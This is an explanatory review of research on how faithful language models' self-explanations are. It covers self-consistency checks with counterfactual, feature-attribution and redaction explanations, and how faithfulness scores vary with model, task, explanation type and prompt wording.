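# How the faithfulness of language models' self-explanations depends on the model, the task and the wording of the prompt

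## What a self-explanation is and how its faithfulness is tested

A self-explanation is a language model's statement of what led to its own answer. Chat systems built on these models will justify almost any answer they give, often without being asked. A user can ask, for example, which words made a review count as negative or why a job application failed, and get a fluent reply. The reply is faithful to the extent that it reports what actually determined the model's answer. Researchers usually test this by changing the input in the way the explanation implies and asking again. Explanations often pass a test with one model or dataset and fail the same test with another, and in some studies the score also changes with the wording of the prompt. It is still unclear whether faithfulness is a stable property of a model or depends on the prompt, the task and the test.

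Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Their worst case is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. Language models can easily produce such explanations. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, cite experiments in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training models on human approval of their replies may work against faithfulness. Plausibility can also rise as faithfulness falls. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in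 LLMs* (2026), a prompt that used a rationale to guide models brought their explanations closer to the evidence people would pick out, but made them less faithful.

### Why faithfulness has no answer key

Researchers can check most things they test in language models against a known right answer, but nobody knows why a model with billions of parameters called a particular review negative. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. Human judges can rate how sensible an explanation sounds, but that only measures plausibility. Checking whether the model got the task right does not help either, because a model can accurately report its reasons for a wrong answer.

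One way to test self-explanations is to train a model to have known preferences and then ask it to report them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 invented characters. Each character chose between two options, such as two apartments or two refrigerators, according to five attributes, which had randomly drawn weights. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned models how heavily they weighted each attribute, the reported weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights inferred from the models' choices. Without fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. So models can correctly report some facts about their decisions. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75. However, this method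 can only check reports about preferences that an experimenter has trained into the model.

For ordinary decisions, every test of faithfulness is a proxy. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, observes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary with the task and the model.

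### A self-consistency check on a rejected résumé

In a self-consistency check, researchers change the input based on the model's explanation, then test in a fresh session whether the model's answer behaves as the explanation implies. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) compares five models across tasks and explanation types, and varies the prompt wording for one model. It illustrates the check with a hiring decision by Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

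A user gives the model a résumé and asks whether the candidate is a good fit for a senior software engineering job, yes or no. The candidate has a degree in biology, and the model answers no. The user then asks for a minimal edit to the résumé, five words or less, that would make the model answer yes. The model changes "Bachelor in Biology" to "BSc in CS" (computer science). This edit implies that the degree was the reason for the rejection. The user opens a new session, pastes in the edited résumé and repeats the original question. The model answers yes, so the explanation passes the test. A second no would have shown that the model had misdescribed its own behaviour, at least for this résumé.

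Passing this check is limited evidence that an explanation is faithful. The check does not test whether a different university would also have flipped the decision. A model also needs no access to its own workings to pass. As Madsen and colleagues point out, it could pass by imitating human judgement well enough, both when it screens résumés and when it edits them. Some researchers conclude that such checks measure consistency rather than faithfulness.

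The session has to be new because a chat model bases each reply on everything earlier in the conversation. In the old session, the model has just been asked for a résumé that earns a yes, and it may answer yes for that reason alone. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) measured how much this can distort the result. Seven open models rewrote inputs to obtain a target answer, and each model then answered its rewritten inputs both with and without the earlier exchange in view. On GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics problems, Google's Gemma 2 27B reached the target number on 6% of its own rewritten problems in a clean session and on 85% with the earlier exchange in view. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 13% and 61%. The models may simply have repeated the target number, since it appeared in the earlier exchange. Having that exchange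 in view can also lower the success rate. On yes-or-no decisions about loans, medical treatment and similar matters, Llama 3.3 70B's success rate was 90% in a clean session and 77% with the exchange in view.

### The explanations that a check can verify

A self-consistency check only works if the explanation implies a definite change to the input, which free prose about reasons often doesn't. Madsen and colleagues used counterfactual, feature attribution and redaction explanations, which all do. In a counterfactual explanation, the model edits the input in a way that is meant to change its answer, as with the résumé above. In a feature attribution explanation, it lists the input words or factors that its answer supposedly depended on. In a redaction explanation, it blanks out those words in a copy of the input. The table applies all three to "I hate waking up early", an example from *Investigating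 Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) that the model has labelled negative.

| Explanation type | What the model writes | What the new session receives | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | "I love waking up early" | The edited sentence | The answer changes to positive |
| Feature attribution | "hate" | The sentence with "hate" blanked out by the researchers | The model can no longer tell the sentiment, or its answer changes |
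| Redaction | "I ■■■■ waking up early" | The model's own blanked-out copy | The same as for feature attribution |

The "or" in the last column covers two different pass rules. Madsen and colleagues let the model answer "unknown", and pass an attribution or redaction only if the model can no longer classify the text. Doi and colleagues pass it if the predicted label changes. If removing "hate" switches the model's answer from negative to positive, the explanation would pass under the second rule but fail under the first, so a score of 30% does not mean the same thing in both studies.

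A model can also pass the test for any of the three types with an uninformative explanation. Blanking out an entire review, for example, would make its sentiment impossible to tell, though Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. Doi and colleagues mostly restrict explanations to a single word, so that a model can't pass by listing or deleting half the sentence. For counterfactuals, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates two requirements. An edit is valid if it changes the model's answer in a new session, and minimal if no smaller edit would have done so. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, and its explanation to the clinician is that it would have predicted low risk at 110. If the prediction in fact changes at 130,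 the explanation is valid but not minimal, and the clinician learns little about where the model's threshold is.

### From single passes to a score

One résumé says almost nothing about a model in general, so researchers repeat the check over many examples and report the share that pass. For model $m$, task $t$, explanation type $e$, prompt $p$ and test $c$, the faithfulness score is

$$S(m,t,e,p,c) = \frac{\text{number of explanations that pass}}{\text{number of explanations checked}}$$

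The score applies only to that one combination, so calling a model "60% faithful" leaves out four of the five factors the score depends on.

Researchers also choose which examples to count when they calculate a faithfulness rate. Madsen and colleagues keep only the examples that the model classified correctly. Otherwise, a model that mistook a positive review for a negative one and was asked to make it negative could pass by leaving it unchanged. Doi and colleagues exclude replies that break the required format because they consider these failures to follow instructions, not failures of faithfulness.

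A low faithfulness score is harder to interpret than a high one, because a different prompt, or another sample from the same model, might have produced an explanation that passes. Madsen and colleagues accept this but still consider even one failing prompt pattern a serious problem, because ordinary users may believe whatever explanation they get. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same model can give different outputs for identical input from one run to the next, and that a change as slight as a missing comma can alter its answer. They want evaluators to account for both.

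*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a worked example of how misleading it can be to test a single combination of prompt and model. The example uses simulated data on language models that grade learners' English, not on faithfulness, but the same arithmetic applies. Repeated runs of one prompt on one model agreed almost perfectly, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. When other prompts and models were counted as equally acceptable graders, the reliability of a single grade was only 0.74. The agreement between runs was therefore evidence only that the grades were repeatable with that one prompt and model.

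### Main effects and interactions

Differences among the scores of several models on several tasks can be described as main effects and interactions. A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the levels of the others, such as one model's average lead over another across all tasks. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another. The table below gives invented scores for two models on the same test, applied to two tasks.

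| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Anyone who looked only at the averages would report that the models are equally faithful and the tasks equally hard. Yet on each task the models lie 40 points apart. If each score is a sum,

$$\text{score} = \text{overall mean} + \text{model effect} + \text{task effect} + \text{interaction},$$

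then every cell here is 60 + 0 + 0 ± 20, and the whole difference is interaction. Had model A scored 80% and 60%, and model B 60% and 40%, there would be no interaction: A would lead by 20 points on both tasks, and task 2 would be 20 points harder for both models.

An interaction can change the size of an effect without reversing its direction. In *Two Factor ANOVAs*, a textbook chapter on crop experiments, Mowers, Harbur and colleagues describe two plant varieties that respond differently to nitrogen fertilizer. In one case, the first variety always yields more, but the margin varies. In the other, the better variety depends on how much nitrogen the farmer applies, so the lines on the graph cross. They call this a crossover interaction and warn that main effects often vanish when it occurs, as in the table above.

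### What the rival answers predict

If faithfulness is a stable property of a model, the ranking of models should stay the same when the task, wording or metric changes, even though scores may vary with the difficulty of the task. Gains from training should also transfer. Madsen and colleagues proposed testing this by training a model to give faithful counterfactuals only and checking whether its attributions and redactions also improve. Doi and colleagues tested for such transfer across explanation types and across tasks. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes training on one type of change to the input and one dataset, then testing on a second type and on other datasets. Sun trains a model to do well on one metric for written reasoning and checks whether its scores on the other metrics rise.

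If faithfulness is an artifact of the prompt, the task and the test, changing any of these should reverse the rankings, as changing the task does in the invented table. Training should then raise scores mainly under the conditions used in training.

Kishore's method, generalizability theory, turns the contrast into a number. It splits the variation in a set of scores into parts and calculates how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to others. Applied to faithfulness, with one task, prompt and test per score, the coefficient would be

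$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{task}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{prompt}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{test}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is a variance and the last term collects higher-order interactions and noise. A stable property would put $G$ near 1 and an artifact would put it near 0, which is its value for the invented table. Task difficulty has no term of its own, since a task that is harder for every model by the same amount moves no model past another.

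Reversals count against stability only if chance cannot explain them. If two models are each tested on their own 100 examples and pass about 60% of them, the margin of error on the gap between their pass rates is about 14 points either way. A ten-point lead on one prompt that becomes a ten-point deficit on another may therefore be due to chance. The two prompts must also ask for the same thing. Kishore calls a paraphrase that changes what is being measured a different instrument, not a different prompt. Replacing "redacted" with "removed" doesn't change the request, but asking for the smallest possible edit instead of any edit that works sets a harder task, and models could well rank differently on it even if faithfulness were perfectly stable.

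Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about explanation methods in general, argued against all-or-nothing verdicts and suggested measuring degrees of faithfulness "at the level of specific models and tasks". A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for some question-answering task. On this view, faithfulness is a property of a model on a kind of task. Faithfulness rankings should then hold when the prompt's wording changes or one set of reviews replaces another, but change between reviews and arithmetic. Faithfulness might instead depend on the model and the type of explanation, so that on every task a model correctly names the words that decided its answer but gives unfaithful counterfactual explanations.

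## The first test to cross models, tasks, explanation types and prompt wordings

Madsen and colleagues were the first to run self-consistency checks on several models, tasks and types of self-explanation in one study, with some variation in the prompts. The study appeared in August 2024 and covers models from 2023, so its scores are out of date, but its design is still in use. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* applies the counterfactual check to newer models, and Doi and colleagues use all three checks to measure the effect of training.

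### The forerunner: ChatGPT on 100 film reviews

The design addresses a problem that arose in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave ChatGPT 100 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of short film reviews. They asked it to classify each sentence as positive or negative and to rate the importance of every word from −1 to 1. Then they deleted the words ChatGPT had ranked highest and measured how much the verdict changed. This is easy with older classifiers, because researchers can read off a probability before and after each deletion. ChatGPT returned only text, so the researchers had it state its confidence as a number.

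Deleting words hardly changed ChatGPT's sentiment score. It gave "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" a score of 0.90, where 1 is fully positive, and still gave it 0.80 without "ever", "greatest", "family-oriented" and "fantasy-adventure". Deleting a single word left the score exactly the same for 82.6% of words when ChatGPT explained before answering, and for 54.5% when it answered first. Deleting the top-ranked word flipped the classification in 16% of sentences when it explained first and 7% when it answered first, compared with about 25% for RoBERTa, an older classifier, in earlier work.

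Standard explanation algorithms did not clearly do better. Occlusion, which deletes each word in turn and records the change, found a word that flipped the verdict in 18% and 14% of sentences. LIME, which fits a regression to many random deletions, did so in 13% and 10%. The explanations scored about the same but differed greatly in which words they marked as important. One possible reason Huang and colleagues considered was that their measures could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

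Two of their decisions matter for later work. ChatGPT sometimes refused to judge a sentence with words missing, so they told it to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense. They also treated each prompt as a separate model, because an answer depends on the prompt as well as on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In their view, the 16% and the 7% describe explanations of two different classifiers, so they did not compare them, and a gap between them is not evidence that ChatGPT's explanations are erratic.

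### Five models, four datasets and an "unknown" option

Madsen and colleagues instead made refusal one of the possible answers. When they ask about a film review, they allow "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown", and tell the model that some words may have been replaced by [REDACTED]. The model gets the same question before and after the explanation, and the test requires no confidence score. An attribution or redaction passes only if the second answer is "unknown", and a counterfactual passes only if that answer is the target label.

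They tested the chat versions of five open models: Llama 2 (7 billion and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 billion and 40 billion) and Mistral 7B. They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI keeps updating them, which makes results impossible to reproduce. They also feared that the licence would make them liable for damages if they published unflattering findings.

The four datasets differ greatly in size. The last column gives the sampling error on a pass rate of 50%, before any discards.

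| Dataset | What the model has to do | Test examples | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Judge whether a film review is positive or negative | 25,000 | ±0.6 points |
| bAbI-1 | Say where a person is, from a few machine-made sentences | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| MCTest | Answer a multiple-choice question about a short story | 600 | ±4.0 points |
| RTE | Decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph | 277 | ±5.9 points |

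The standard counterfactual prompt names the target label and asks for as few edits as possible. The attribution prompt asks for the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined", and the redaction prompt includes the same condition. Only the review, story or paragraph may change, while the question, the answer options and the statement to be judged stay fixed. Each prompt also tells the model not to explain its answer, because the check cannot verify the extra text.

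The researchers ran each prompt once per example, with a fixed random seed and settings that allow little randomness. They copied the settings from a public chat site to match the conditions of ordinary use. Before scoring, they threw out refusals and misclassified examples.

### Which explanations passed

For Llama 2 70B, the type of explanation that passed depended on the task. Madsen and colleagues published their scores as charts, so the table gives their verdicts rather than percentages.

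| Llama 2 70B | IMDB | MCTest | bAbI-1 | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Faithful | Not faithful | Not faithful | Not faithful |
| Feature attribution | Not faithful | Not faithful | Faithful | Faithful |

Llama 2 70B's redactions followed nearly the same pattern as its attributions. This is a crossover interaction, because the results on film reviews would support asking the model for counterfactuals, while the results on RTE would support the opposite.

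The other models had different strengths. Counterfactuals from Llama 2 and Mistral were consistently faithful only on film reviews, and Falcon's did badly on every task. In feature attribution, Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B did very poorly, but Mistral 7B was far ahead of every other model on film reviews, including one ten times its size. Falcon 40B's redactions did much better than the other models' on film reviews and the MCTest stories, but worse than Falcon 7B's on bAbI-1. Larger models were generally more faithful, except for Falcon.

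On film reviews alone, counterfactuals were the most faithful explanations for Llama 2, feature attribution for Mistral and redaction for Falcon 40B. Falcon 40B scored lower than Llama 2 and Mistral on counterfactuals but higher than both on redaction. The test set has 25,000 reviews, so chance can't explain this reversal. It is strong evidence against the idea that some models are more faithful than others whatever they are asked to do. Madsen and colleagues note that earlier studies of explanation algorithms also found that faithfulness varied with the model and the dataset, so the pattern is not limited to models that explain themselves.

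Some of the difference between tasks probably comes from the texts. A bAbI-1 question depends on two words, a person and a place, whereas a film reviewer may repeat a verdict many times. One reviewer calls a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly "awful" and "the worst film I have seen in a long time", and complains about its American feel and its hero's Irish accent. Llama 2 70B named "awful" and "worst" as the decisive words. When the researchers blanked out both words, the complaints remained and the model still answered "negative", so the attribution failed the test. Both words may well have influenced the answer, but the model was prompted to list every cue that would be enough on its own, and a long review has more of those to miss.

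Repetition in the text doesn't explain every failure, though. When Llama 2 70B had to redact the same review itself, it blanked out "aKelly", "America" and "Irish" but left in "awful" and "worst".

### What changing the wording did

Madsen and colleagues varied the prompt wording only for Llama 2 70B, so there is much less evidence on wording than on models and tasks. They tested six versions of the prompt for each explanation type, combining three personas with two other wording options. The personas were a neutral question ("What is the sentiment"), one addressed to the model ("What would you classify") and one about people ("What would a human classify"). Counterfactual prompts gave the target label either explicitly, such as "positive", or implicitly, as the opposite of the current label. Attribution and redaction prompts used either [REDACTED] or [REMOVED] as the marker.

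Rewording the prompts barely changed the scores, except on the two multiple-choice datasets, bAbI-1 and MCTest, where it mattered whether the counterfactual prompt named its target. The researchers had expected this, since an explicit target leaves one right answer and an implicit one may leave several. Under Kishore's distinction between a paraphrase and a different instrument, the implicit prompt is a different instrument on these datasets. So the study supports dependence on the model, the task and the explanation type, but not on phrasing.

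One of the paper's worked examples suggests a further reason for the exception. The model reads "Mary went back to the office. Then, John went back to the bathroom" and has to say where Mary is. Given an implicit target and the "human" persona, Llama 2 70B moved Mary to the hallway and added a note that a human would now answer "hallway". The researchers' procedure was to remove such additions, but this one stayed in the text given to the new session, which answered "hallway". With an explicit target and the same persona, the model made the same change without adding a note. The new session answered "office", and the explanation failed. The explanation that passed therefore had the answer written into the input, though a single example can't show how often this happened.

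If a model can predict its own behaviour, asking what "you" would say might produce better explanations than asking what a human would say. The study used personas to test this and found that it didn't, which is consistent with the model imitating human judgement in both cases. But the evidence is weak, because in the worked examples the persona changes in the classification question as well as in the request for an explanation. On Huang and colleagues' view, each persona then creates its own classifier, so the study compares three classifiers, each tested against its own explanations.

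A stable average can also hide changes in individual verdicts. In one RTE example, Llama 2 70B was given a paragraph about Microsoft raising Hotmail's storage allowance to 250MB. It had to edit the paragraph so that the statement "Microsoft's Hotmail has raised its storage capacity to 250MB" would no longer follow. With the neutral wording, it replaced the increase with a vague change of storage policy. The new session answered "unknown", which counted as a failure because the target was "no". With the "human" wording, its edit kept an increase but dropped the figure, the new session answered "no", and the explanation passed. If similar numbers of examples switch in each direction, the average stays about the same, but a user who rewords the request may get an explanation that fails where the first one passed.

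None of the variants changed how long the explanation could be, whether it came before or after the answer, or how much the model reasoned before writing it. Llama 2 70B's stability under small changes in wording is therefore little evidence of how it would respond to these larger changes.

### How a readiness to answer "unknown" changes the score

The answer "unknown" made a counterfactual fail in the Hotmail example, but it makes a feature attribution of the same paragraph pass. Llama 2 70B listed eight terms, including "Microsoft", "Hotmail", "storage capacity" and "250MB". With nearly all of them blanked out, the new session answered "unknown", so the attribution counted as faithful. Some models readily answer "unknown" when information is missing, while others guess. This tendency can raise or lower a model's score without any difference in self-knowledge.

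The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose a share $q$ of a model's attributions name the words its answer really depended on. Let $u_1$ be the chance that it answers "unknown" when those words are gone, and $u_0$ the chance that it does so when other words are gone. Its pass rate is then

$$S = q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_0$$

Two hypothetical models both name the right words 60% of the time. The cautious one, with $u_1 = 0.9$ and $u_0 = 0.5$, scores 74%. The bold one, with $u_1 = 0.4$ and $u_0 = 0.05$, scores 26%, although their explanations are equally good.

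Most of that gap would disappear if researchers added a control. They would blank out the same number of randomly chosen words, which gives a rough estimate of $u_0$, and subtract the result from the pass rate. The two invented models would then score 24 and 21 points. Madsen and colleagues report the pass rate without this correction.

Models differ in how often they classify a text even when every word of it is masked. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) masked every word of 200 food recall notices and 200 film review excerpts, then asked three models to classify them. Meta's Llama 3 8B replied that the text was missing for 83% of the notices but 19% of the reviews. Google's Gemma 2B labelled every masked notice a biological hazard, and Gemma 7B labelled 92% of them "foreign bodies".

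If "the text is missing" counted as "unknown", redacting the entire text would pass 83% of the time on one task and 19% on the other for the same model. The exact rates would probably change in Madsen and colleagues' set-up, because the prompt that Randl and colleagues print for the film reviews offers only the two sentiment labels. Randl and colleagues also masked words with different symbols for Llama and Gemma, which they think may explain why the two model families behaved differently.

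This readiness to answer "unknown" may explain some of the 2024 results. On RTE, Llama 2 70B did well on attributions, which need an "unknown" answer, and badly on counterfactuals, which fail if the model answers "unknown". Falcon 40B's good redactions and poor counterfactuals on film reviews also fit. But if nothing else mattered, the same model should lead on both attributions and redactions of film reviews, and Mistral led on attributions while Falcon 40B led on redactions. Their explanations must have differed in which words they removed, or in how many.

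A single model can also respond erratically to blanks. When asked to redact the passage about Mary and John, Llama 2 70B blanked out both rooms. In the new session it still answered "office", though that word now appeared only among the answer options. When asked instead to list the important words, it named "back" and "office". The researchers blanked those out, and it answered "unknown". The redaction therefore failed the test, while the attribution passed even though "back" doesn't indicate where Mary is.

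### What else can move a pass rate

Madsen and colleagues set no limit on the number of words removed, which is a problem in itself. Hardly any reader could say whether the statement follows from the Hotmail paragraph when the company, the product and the amount are all missing. That long list of words passed the test, even though the two well-chosen words from the Ned Kelly review failed it.

Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. Told to make as few edits as possible to the Ned Kelly review, Llama 2 70B wrote an almost entirely new one that praised the film as a must-see, and this passed the test. Mayne and colleagues later found that many models, without further instructions, also write counterfactuals that change the answer by changing far more of the text than necessary. Llama 2's success on film reviews may therefore mean little more than that it can write a favourable review and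 recognise one.

The result of a counterfactual check also depends on how well the model does the task. In the explicit-target versions of the Mary example, the model sensibly edited the story to put her in the hallway, but still answered "office" in a new session. The explanation rightly failed the check, since the answer evidently did not follow the room named in the text. But it failed because the model misread a two-sentence story, and a model that reads badly will tend to fail even when its edits are sensible. Madsen and colleagues report that accuracy was low on most of their tasks.

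Discarding misclassified examples only partly solves this, because a model that classifies the original text correctly may still misclassify the edited one. It also leaves each model with its own set of examples, so two models' scores on MCTest may come from different stories, and the mix of labels may be uneven.

Discarding misclassified examples matters most on RTE. With all 277 examples, the margin of error on the gap between two models near 50% is about 8 points. If each model misclassified a third of them, the margin would be about 10 points. Small differences on RTE are therefore not good evidence of a real difference, but the contrast between Llama 2 70B's attributions and counterfactuals is large enough to count.

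Madsen and colleagues took only one sample per prompt. They acknowledge that a failure may therefore be due to the prompt or that particular sample rather than the model.

### Newer models and a different pair of tasks

Randl and colleagues compared an objective task with a subjective one. The objective task was to sort food recall notices into six kinds of hazard, such as allergens or bacteria, where one or two words are usually enough to identify the hazard. The subjective task was to judge the sentiment of short film review excerpts, where the evidence is spread across the text. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that changed the model's answer.

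| Model | Food recalls | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma 7B | 41% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 94% |

The task made a large difference for every model but did not meaningfully reverse their order. Gemma 2B came last on both tasks. Gemma 7B led Llama 3 8B by 12 points on food recalls, slightly more than chance would explain with 200 texts, and the two were level on film reviews. These results fit a stable ranking of models better than the crossovers in the 2024 study by Madsen and colleagues do, but three models and one explanation type are limited evidence.

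The food task had six labels instead of two, and the models were bad at it. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.30 to 0.36, against 0.89 to 0.95 on film reviews. The gap between the tasks therefore does not show that objective tasks are worse for self-explanation. Skill at a task is also not enough to make explanations faithful. Gemma 2B classified the reviews about as well as Gemma 7B (0.89 against 0.90) but changed its own answer less than half as often.

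The failures on food recalls were often near misses. Llama 3 8B would replace "salmonella" with "E. coli", which changes the right word but leaves the hazard biological. The Gemma models tended to put "salmonella" in bold and change nothing. Randl and colleagues had asked for a version that would "flip your assessment" but did not name a new category. A similarly implicit target made a difference on Madsen and colleagues' multiple-choice tasks. Randl and colleagues think that naming a category would help, but they did not compare prompts.

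They also scored the same counterfactuals by treating the words the model had changed as its list of important words, then masking them in order to see how soon the answer changed. On food recalls, Gemma 7B led on the first measure, but Llama 3 8B led on the second, where its counterfactuals did well and those of the Gemma models were among the worst of all the explanations tested. Replacing "salmonella" with "E. coli", for example, scores zero on the first measure but gets full credit on the second for identifying the word.

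The important phrases that the models listed did about as well on food recalls as those that human experts had marked. Randl and colleagues conclude that such explanations score well because they mimic human judgement. The experts had no access to the models, so a list can evidently do well on this test without such access.

*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, extended the comparison to three tasks and to models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Self-explanations again largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the model's decision process, and many counterfactuals did not change the answer. The paper's remedy for failed counterfactuals is to generate several candidates with more randomness, test each one and keep those that change the answer. It also gives a formula for how many tries this takes.

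Repeated tries can help a lot. If each try had an independent 29% chance of success, Llama 3 8B's rate on food recalls, seven tries would produce at least one working counterfactual 91% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some texts are harder than others. Users get an explanation that at least passes the check, but the pass rate no longer measures the model, because only explanations that pass are kept. The number of tries needed would be a better measure. It would distinguish a model that never produces a working edit for a given text from one that produces it every third time, which a single sample per example cannot do.

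## Counterfactuals that models write for themselves, by size, family and instruction

Madsen and colleagues found that larger models were generally more faithful, but they tested no more than two sizes of any model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, from September 2026, covers four versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and six of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 72 billion. The models date from 2024 and are well behind today's best, but their range of sizes makes it possible to separate the effects of size and family.

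Each model did two tasks. In the first, it judged whether a film review was positive or negative. In the second, it answered yes or no to whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs from the e-SNLI dataset. Models couldn't answer "unknown", so how readily they would choose that answer can't affect the scores. The researchers also turned off random sampling. They asked for counterfactuals in three ways, which gives 60 flip rates across ten models and two tasks.

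The film review test set contains 199 reviews, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "movie_rationales"*. Every flip rate on reviews in the study is a multiple of 1/199, so the researchers evidently counted all the reviews for every model, including those it misclassified. All ten models were therefore tested on the same texts, unlike those in Madsen and colleagues' study.

Misclassified texts are counted too, because a model can faithfully explain a wrong answer. In the study's e-SNLI example, the paragraph is "An animal is running outside", and the model answers that it follows that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field. This is wrong, since the animal could be a horse. The model then changes "animal" to "cat" and answers no, so the counterfactual passes.

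### Three ways of asking

In the baseline condition, the model gets the text and the label in a fresh session, with a request for minimal changes "so that the classifier would predict" the opposite label. The prompt doesn't mention that the model itself is the classifier. A model could therefore follow the instruction with an edit that would work on any competent classifier.

In the chat-history condition, the model's context still includes its own classification when it writes the counterfactual. The model then answers the edited text without that exchange in its context, unlike in the comparison by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues.

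In the rationale-first condition, the model lists the words that caused the label and then changes only "a minimal set" of those words. This adds both a reasoning step and a restriction on which words can change, so any effect could come from either.

### Flip rates rise steeply with size, then level off

Larger models were much more likely to write counterfactuals that flipped their own answers. The rank correlation between size and flip rate was 0.87, where 1 would mean that a larger model always had a higher flip rate. In a regression that controlled for dataset, family and prompt, the flip rate rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling of size (95% interval 9.2 to 14.7). The table averages the study's flip rates over the three prompts.

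| Model | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 4% | 20% |
| Llama 3B | 46% | 23% |
| Llama 8B | 90% | 63% |
| Llama 70B | 89% | 88% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 12% | 51% |
| Qwen 3B | 26% | 64% |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen 14B | 80% | 87% |
| Qwen 32B | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen 72B | 87% | 94% |

The gain of 12 points per doubling in model size is an average: scores rise steeply among small models and barely at all among large ones. On reviews, Qwen gains 48 points between 3B and 7B, little more than one doubling. From 7B to 72B, more than three doublings, its average over both tasks rises by only 12 points, or 3 to 4 per doubling. Llama gains about as much per doubling from 8B to 70B, all of it on e-SNLI.

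Some flattening is inevitable, because a flip rate can't exceed 100%. The study therefore fitted a model of the odds, and found that each doubling of size roughly doubles the odds of a flip, which would raise a flip rate of 50% to 67%, or one of 90% to 95%. The fit still overestimates flip rates for the larger models. Starting from Qwen 7B's average of 79%, it predicts about 97% for Qwen 72B, whose actual average was 90%.

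The steep part of the curve is hard to interpret because differences among the smallest models may have more to do with how they classify than with how well they predict their own behaviour. Under the baseline prompt, Llama 1B rewrote about half of each review, measured by edit distance, yet its answer changed only 3% of the time. It may give almost the same verdict whatever it reads, in which case few edits could change its answer. On e-SNLI, Qwen 1.5B changed its answer about half the time, which is also the rate that random guessing between two answers would produce.

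Llama's largest jump also coincides with a change of release, since the 1B and 3B models belong to release 3.2 and the 8B and 70B models to release 3.1. A change of release can't explain Qwen's jump between 3B and 7B, because all six Qwen models come from one release.

The study takes the trend to mean that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. In support, it reports that larger models' edits fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as evidence (a rank correlation of 0.78). But we would also expect this if larger models were simply better at reading and editing. A useful control would be to test each model's counterfactuals on the other models. If Qwen 72B's edits flipped Llama 70B's answers as often as they flipped Qwen's own, the flip rate would mostly measure editing skill.

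### Where the order of the models reverses

Which of two similarly sized models is more faithful can depend on the task. Under the baseline prompt, Llama 3B flips 43.7% of its answers on reviews and Qwen 3B flips 21.6%. But on e-SNLI, Llama 3B flips 20.7% and Qwen 3B flips 55.4%. The next table shows Llama's lead, in percentage points, over the Qwen model closest in size. A negative value means Qwen leads.

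| Models compared | Task | Baseline | Chat history | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Qwen 1.5B | Reviews | −13.6 | −3.0 | −8.1 |
| Llama 1B, Qwen 1.5B | e-SNLI | −30.4 | −19.9 | −44.6 |
| Llama 3B, Qwen 3B | Reviews | +22.1 | +19.6 | +17.6 |
| Llama 3B, Qwen 3B | e-SNLI | −34.7 | −40.6 | −47.1 |
| Llama 8B, Qwen 7B | Reviews | +15.1 | +21.1 | +12.6 |
| Llama 8B, Qwen 7B | e-SNLI | −15.2 | −25.9 | −21.1 |
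| Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | Reviews | −11.6 | +11.1 | +6.5 |
| Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | e-SNLI | −6.5 | −4.3 | −4.7 |

The crossover between tasks at 3B appears under all three prompts, and it appears again at 7B to 8B. Llama 8B narrowly has the highest average of all ten models on reviews, but only the seventh highest on e-SNLI. These reversals are too large and consistent to be an accident of one prompt.

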